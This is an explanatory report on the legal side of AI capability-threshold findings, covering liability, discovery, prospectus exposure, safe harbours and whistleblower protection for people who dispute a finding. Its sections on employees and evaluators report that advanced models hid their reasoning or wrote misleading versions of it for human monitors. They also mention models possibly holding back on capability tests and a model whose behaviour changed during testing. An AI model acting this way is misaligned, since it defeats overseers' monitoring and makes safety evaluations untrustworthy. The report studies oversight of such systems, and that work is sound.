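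A finding can also affect punitive damages, which are awarded in addition to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. To win punitive damages from a company, the plaintiff must also tie that conduct to an officer, a director or a senior manager. That connection is often hard to prove, but OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision, so the record of a determination may prove it.

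The same record can protect the company. If a developer designated a model as High as a precaution, installed safeguards and tested them, a jury will struggle to find conscious disregard. A careful negative finding also helps, if the tests were reasonable. The developer is most exposed when it finds that a model is dangerous and then leaves out the safeguards its own framework requires. Even then, the plaintiff has to show that the missing safeguards contributed to the harm.

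### Discovery and privilege

In a United States lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A plaintiff could ask for the Capabilities Report, earlier drafts, and messages in which staff argued about the result. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but it does not protect the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into an email about test scores does not shield the scores from discovery. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

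Capital One tried to use that second rule after a hacker stole data about roughly 100 million people in the United States in 2019. The bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate, and the bank argued that Mandiant's report was protected because the bank expected lawsuits. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing. Mandiant already had a contract for this kind of work, and the court concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar report even without the prospect of lawsuits. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

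A Capabilities Report would be even harder to protect from disclosure, because OpenAI's framework requires one whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit, and the Safety Advisory Group uses it to make a business decision. A lawyer's separate memo on whether a High finding would breach SB 53 would probably stay privileged. A court could keep dangerous technical details out of public view while letting the plaintiff's experts read them.

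Developers can contest such demands, but a state may then cite their resistance in a lawsuit. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company stonewalled, answering the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. When the subpoena arrived, OpenAI had said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

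### What a determination in a prospectus exposes a company to

Anthropic made its determination on automated research public through its share prospectus, so securities law applies to it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly listed shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

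Share buyers' claims could be much larger than any penalty under SB 53. On 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares, including some from existing shareholders, at $70 to $78 each. At the midpoint, the sale would raise about $61 billion. If a misleading statement about the threshold later accounted for a $5 fall below the offering price, buyers could claim up to about $4.1 billion. Anthropic could reduce this amount by showing that some of the fall had other causes.

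A determination is largely an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an honest opinion is not false under section 11 just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. Anthropic based its determination on expected progress, so a court could ask whether its internal forecasts supported that expectation and whether it had left out serious doubts. The safe harbour that American law gives many corporate forecasts does not cover those made in an initial public offering.

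Companies can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. Anthropic therefore had good reason to replace "may imminently meet" once it had determined that it met the threshold. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so correcting a draft before then reduces the exposure.

Investors could bring a claim that Anthropic exaggerated its lead if progress does not speed up, or that it understated the risk if progress does speed up and regulators intervene. Leaving out a determination it had already made would also have been legally risky, because investors could call that a material omission.

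People other than investors can also use the filing. Two days after the 10 November amendment, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic gave that warning to protect itself against shareholder claims, but the nonprofits cite it as evidence that the company knows its products are dangerous.

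### Whether liability discourages looking

Critics of liability worry that developers will avoid findings that others can use against them. The GPT-5.3-Codex case partly supports this worry. OpenAI treated the model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution, although its evidence did not strictly require this, and the Midas Project based its complaint on that decision. But a developer that wrongly denies a crossing can also be punished.

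Both effects fit into the earlier decision rule, in which *p* is the probability that the model has crossed, *C* the cost of needless safeguards and *L* the loss from a missed crossing. Let *D* be the legal cost of designating the model, which the developer bears whether or not the model has really crossed. Let *M* be the expected penalty for wrongly denying a crossing. Designation is cheaper when

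$$(1-p)\,C + D < p\,(L+M), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C+D}{C+L+M}.$$

With invented values for all four, the cut-off moves as follows:

| Legal consequences | *D* | *M* | Cut-off if *C* = 1, *L* = 50 | Cut-off if *C* = 1, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| Only designation is costly | 4 | 0 | 10% | Never designates |
| Both | 4 | 20 | 7% | 23% |
| Only wrong denial is costly | 0 | 20 | 1.4% | 4.5% |

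In the column with *L* = 50, the company counts all the harm to the public. Legal exposure on both sides makes this company less cautious, because the penalty for denial offsets only part of the cost of designating. It waits until the probability reaches 7% instead of 2%. To bring the cut-off back to 2%, *M* would have to be 204, or 51 times *D*.

The last column describes a company that counts only a fiftieth of the harm. The same legal exposure lowers this company's cut-off from 50% to 23%, making it more cautious. Liability therefore does the most good with developers who would otherwise care least about public safety.

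The result depends on *M* being large enough. If needless safeguards cost $10 million, one unit in the table is $10 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation would then add at most 0.1 to *M*, even if the state were certain to discover the violation. A European fine of $600 million with a one-in-three chance of being imposed would add 20.

Avoiding a test is a different decision from denying its result. Suppose the company with *L* = 1 has a model with a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold. Even if a perfect test were free to run, testing would cost the company 0.2 on average, because it would pay *D* whenever the model had crossed. If the law punishes every missed crossing, skipping the test costs an average of 0.05 × 21, or about 1.05, so the company tests. If the law punishes only companies that knew of the crossing, skipping the test costs just 0.05 on average, so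 the company prefers to skip it.

The critics are right that laws that punish only knowledge give developers a reason not to test. Existing rules mostly avoid this problem. SB 53 requires a developer to carry out the assessments in its framework, the Code of Practice requires tests, and negligence law covers dangers that a company should have known about. A developer that wants to stay ignorant would more likely run weak tests than none, and outsiders have difficulty detecting weak elicitation.

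Pressure to deny that a model has crossed a threshold also predates these laws. Gallagher recounts that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure came mainly from the commercial cost of slowing down, which would remain even if lawmakers abolished every legal penalty.

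### Proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. California's SB 813, for example, would have given developers of certified models a legal defence. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have protected developers from some claims over professionals' use of AI if they published documentation about their models. That protection would not have covered reckless or wilful misconduct.

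Broad immunity of this kind lowers *M* as well as *D*. In the table, removing both returns the company with *L* = 1 to a cut-off of 50%, while removing only *D* lowers it to 4.5%. A good safe harbour would therefore protect designation but keep the penalty for wrong denials. For instance, courts could refuse to treat a precautionary designation as proof that the model had the capability. California already has a similar rule that stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence.

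A 2005 federal law gives American hospitals another form of protection. They can send analyses of medical errors to patient-safety organisations without having to disclose them to people who sue, though patients' original records remain available. An equivalent rule for AI could protect staff's frank discussion of a borderline result but not the test transcripts. The drawback is that this discussion may be the only evidence that executives ignored their own experts.

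Lawmakers could also require some safeguards regardless of what a developer finds. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to monitor GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it classified the model as High, and the dispute over long-range autonomy would have mattered much less.

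## Employees who disagree, and the law that protects them

Courts and regulators rarely examine a finding unless someone gives them a reason to doubt it, and that person may have to be an employee. The staff who run the tests know whether a tool crashed, whether a manager cut the schedule, and which experts objected to the final wording. When ChatGPT agent's behaviour changed during SecureBio's tests, its low scores would have misled anyone who didn't know about the change. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the people who drafted OpenAI's framework would know whether they had meant to limit the extra safeguards to models with long-range autonomy.

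### What employees have objected to

The best-known complaint about rushed testing dates from July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch was stressful for staff. The complaint was about the process, and nobody has shown that the resulting assessment was wrong.

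Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

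Most employee dissent in 2026 has concerned issues other than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In January, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans.

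The warnings became more severe after the Hugging Face break-in. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a July letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though this doesn't imply that he thinks any of Anthropic's threshold findings were wrong.

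### The OpenAI firings and the November reports

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. Wang says OpenAI told her instead that she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access.

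OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. It did not explain what the breach was in its statement, which is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Korbak and Balesni say they received nothing in writing, according to the Journal's report. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but employees who believe the researchers will be more careful about whom they talk to. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns.

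The three researchers had argued against designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to read, and Korbak had wanted METR to have more access during the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* describes Korbak as one of the more outspoken people inside OpenAI about how hard GPT-6 Astra was to monitor. These concerns are more relevant to capability determinations than Coxon's warning, because a developer that can't follow a model's reasoning is less likely to notice that the model held back on a test. However, the researchers' letter was about monitoring, openness and outside access rather than a mistaken finding.

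*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts given in November by more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees reportedly no longer believed the companies could release their unreleased models safely, and some wanted training to stop. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. If that is accurate, those models' low scores on capability tests deserve less trust. But the sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge how much of the evidence each had seen.

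An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

None of these employees appears to have publicly challenged a particular finding that a model was below a threshold. They may have agreed with the findings, settled their objections internally, or kept quiet because the evidence was confidential. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that the findings were sound.

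### Reporting a problem inside the company

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. The route to the board matters for capability determinations because a complaint about one would usually be a complaint about the officer's own work.

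Any OpenAI employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework or a concern about how the company applies it. OpenAI published the policy in 2024. In it, the company offers an anonymous hotline and tells staff that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent them from reporting to government agencies.

These channels are better suited to reporting breaches of procedure than bad judgment. Staff who skip a required test have breached the framework, but executives who see all the results and give too much weight to the reassuring ones may have complied with it fully, because the frameworks let them decide how to weigh the evidence.

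Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI released most former employees from such terms in 2024. But people who are free to criticise a company may still have to keep its test results secret. Before OpenAI fired him, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, but he could not have published a model's transcripts to support his criticism.

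### What California protects

SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107. The strongest protections apply to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that courts could read this broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risk. A person who tests models for biological-weapons capability would probably qualify under either reading.

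Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the main section of the law. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who discloses information with "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. An employee whose belief was reasonable is protected even if it turns out to be wrong. The developer also can't use a contract or policy to prevent such a disclosure.

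Other employees rely on California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. Those violations now include breaches of SB 53, such as a large developer's failure to follow its published framework. Only covered employees are protected when they report a danger that involves no violation.

The law protects a covered employee's report only if it goes to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI points out that the law does not define "federal authority" and that the term may exclude members of Congress. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the fired OpenAI researchers could not rely on this section of the law for anything they told METR or Greenblatt. Balesni also says he discussed his proposal on model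 designs with a board member and a senior executive. Those conversations might qualify for protection if he reasonably believed that he was disclosing a specific danger.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Whoever uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in the report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI warns that if the company works out who sent an honest but poorly supported report and retaliates, that person may have no claim under the section. The law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the sender, which would be easy if only six people saw a set of transcripts.

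An employee who sues must first show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. This second standard is demanding, which helps employees in the many cases where the company gives an unrelated reason that outsiders can't check. A court can also award attorney's fees and order temporary relief while the case continues, taking into account whether the punishment would frighten other employees. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

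It is less clear what happens to an employee's report. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual report on the disclosures the office has reviewed, but only in anonymised and combined form.

### Europe, and a bill in Congress

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, including employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, and anyone who works under the direction of a contractor or supplier. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly applied to breaches of the AI Act. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach, which can include conduct that technically obeys the rules but defeats their purpose. If the person then suffers harm, such as dismissal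 or a cancelled contract, the company must prove that it had another justified reason.

In November 2025, the European AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask the sender further questions. Under the directive, a person may also go public if the authorities do not take appropriate action in time, normally within three months, or if there is reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. California's law has no such provision.

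But the directive works through member states' national laws. An employee in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but European courts may not protect a job under a Californian contract. LawAI notes that California's law likewise covers only people whose employment contracts fall under Californian law. An evaluator in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would probably have to rely on British law.

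The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety.

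If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley is a Republican, but his bill has support from both parties.

Anthropic's stock-market listing gives its staff another form of protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress about conduct they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee who thought the company had misled investors about its automated-research determination could therefore report it with the Act's protection. OpenAI's staff could not make the same claim about their own company because it has not yet listed its shares.

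### An evaluator who doubts a finding

Suppose a developer gives its new model a long virology task 30 times. The average score is 45%, and any score below 50% counts as evidence that the model lacks the capability. An evaluator then discovers that the model's search tool had failed in 10 of the runs. Those runs averaged 15%, and the other 20 averaged 60%:

$$\frac{10 \times 15\% + 20 \times 60\%}{30} = 45\%.$$

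Without the faulty runs, the model scores above the mark, so the test no longer helps rule out the capability. She tells her managers, who reply that other evidence is reassuring, record the threshold as "not reached", and publish a summary in which they state that the model scored below the mark. It is not clear that anyone has broken a law, because the framework has no rule for treating failed runs and the executives may honestly believe their conclusion.

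In California, the evaluator could argue that the summary is misleading. She has the run logs, so her suspicion is reasonable even if a court later decides that the executives acted in good faith. She could report it to the attorney general and would have a strong claim if the company then fired her. Her protection is less clear before the company publishes anything, which is when she might want to delay the release. With no public statement to challenge, she would have to argue that the testing breached the framework or that the model poses a specific and substantial danger.

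The argument from danger depends on how likely the capability is. With the invented figures used earlier for a rule-out test, a model that fails has a 5% chance of being dangerous. For a model that passes, the chance is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.66.$$

The broken tool could therefore make a 66% chance look like 5%. But the law does not specify how probable a danger must be, and the executives could say that their other tests lower the figure again. Her case for a substantial danger is weaker still if the company keeps its biological safeguards on whatever the finding.

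Now suppose that a self-employed contractor finds the same fault, or that an employee of an outside testing firm does.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Protected when reporting to officials or managers, if she reasonably suspects a violation or a serious danger | Protected if a member state's law governs her job and she reasonably suspects a breach | Protected if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond to a specific danger |
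| Contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats him as an employee | Protected on the same terms | Protected on the same terms |
| Outside tester | Not protected against the developer | Protected if she learned of the fault through her work | Unclear unless she counts as an independent contractor |

The contractor could argue that he is really an employee, especially if he works full-time for one developer on a long contract. He would be better off in New York, where the general whistleblower law covers contractors and dangers to the public, as LawAI notes. The outside tester's employer might not want to punish her, but the developer could end the firm's access or decline to hire it again. California's new rules don't prevent that. The directive treats canceling a contract early as retaliation, but a developer that never offers another contract would be hard to challenge.

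### Keeping secrets while protecting reports

Developers have good reasons to control what their staff disclose. Detailed results from biology or cybersecurity tests can help attackers, and leaked designs can help competitors. Leaks can also make safety worse. In September, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused and said he worried it might start a race to build models nobody could monitor.

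These are strong reasons against unrestricted publication but much weaker ones against a confidential report to a regulator. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and the attorney general's annual report must leave out trade secrets. Many complaints about a determination also contain nothing dangerous. The evaluator in the example could explain that a search tool had failed in 10 of 30 runs without describing any virology. Denying the same protection to a contractor who reports the same fact to the same office has little security benefit.

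Wider protection would also bring more mistaken reports. A specialist may see only one test and not know that others contradict it, and investigators in an attorney general's office may not recognize the mistake. That is a reason to give the office scientific staff, as LawAI recommends, rather than to exclude from protection the contractors and outside testers who now do much of the testing.

Companies could also make it clearer what employees may tell evaluators. Under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it says have a high risk of leaking. Korbak wants developers to write clear rules of this kind. Employees would know what they could safely discuss, and a company that fired someone for oversharing could point to the rule that person had broken.

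Going public is harder to regulate because nobody can take the information back. The EU's rule that employees should generally try the authorities first is sensible, but three months is a long time to wait in this industry. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model. An evaluator who reported a faulty test on the day of that warning could still have been waiting for an answer two months after the release. A developer could shorten that wait by attaching its testers' written objections to the evidence that decision-makers and regulators receive before release.
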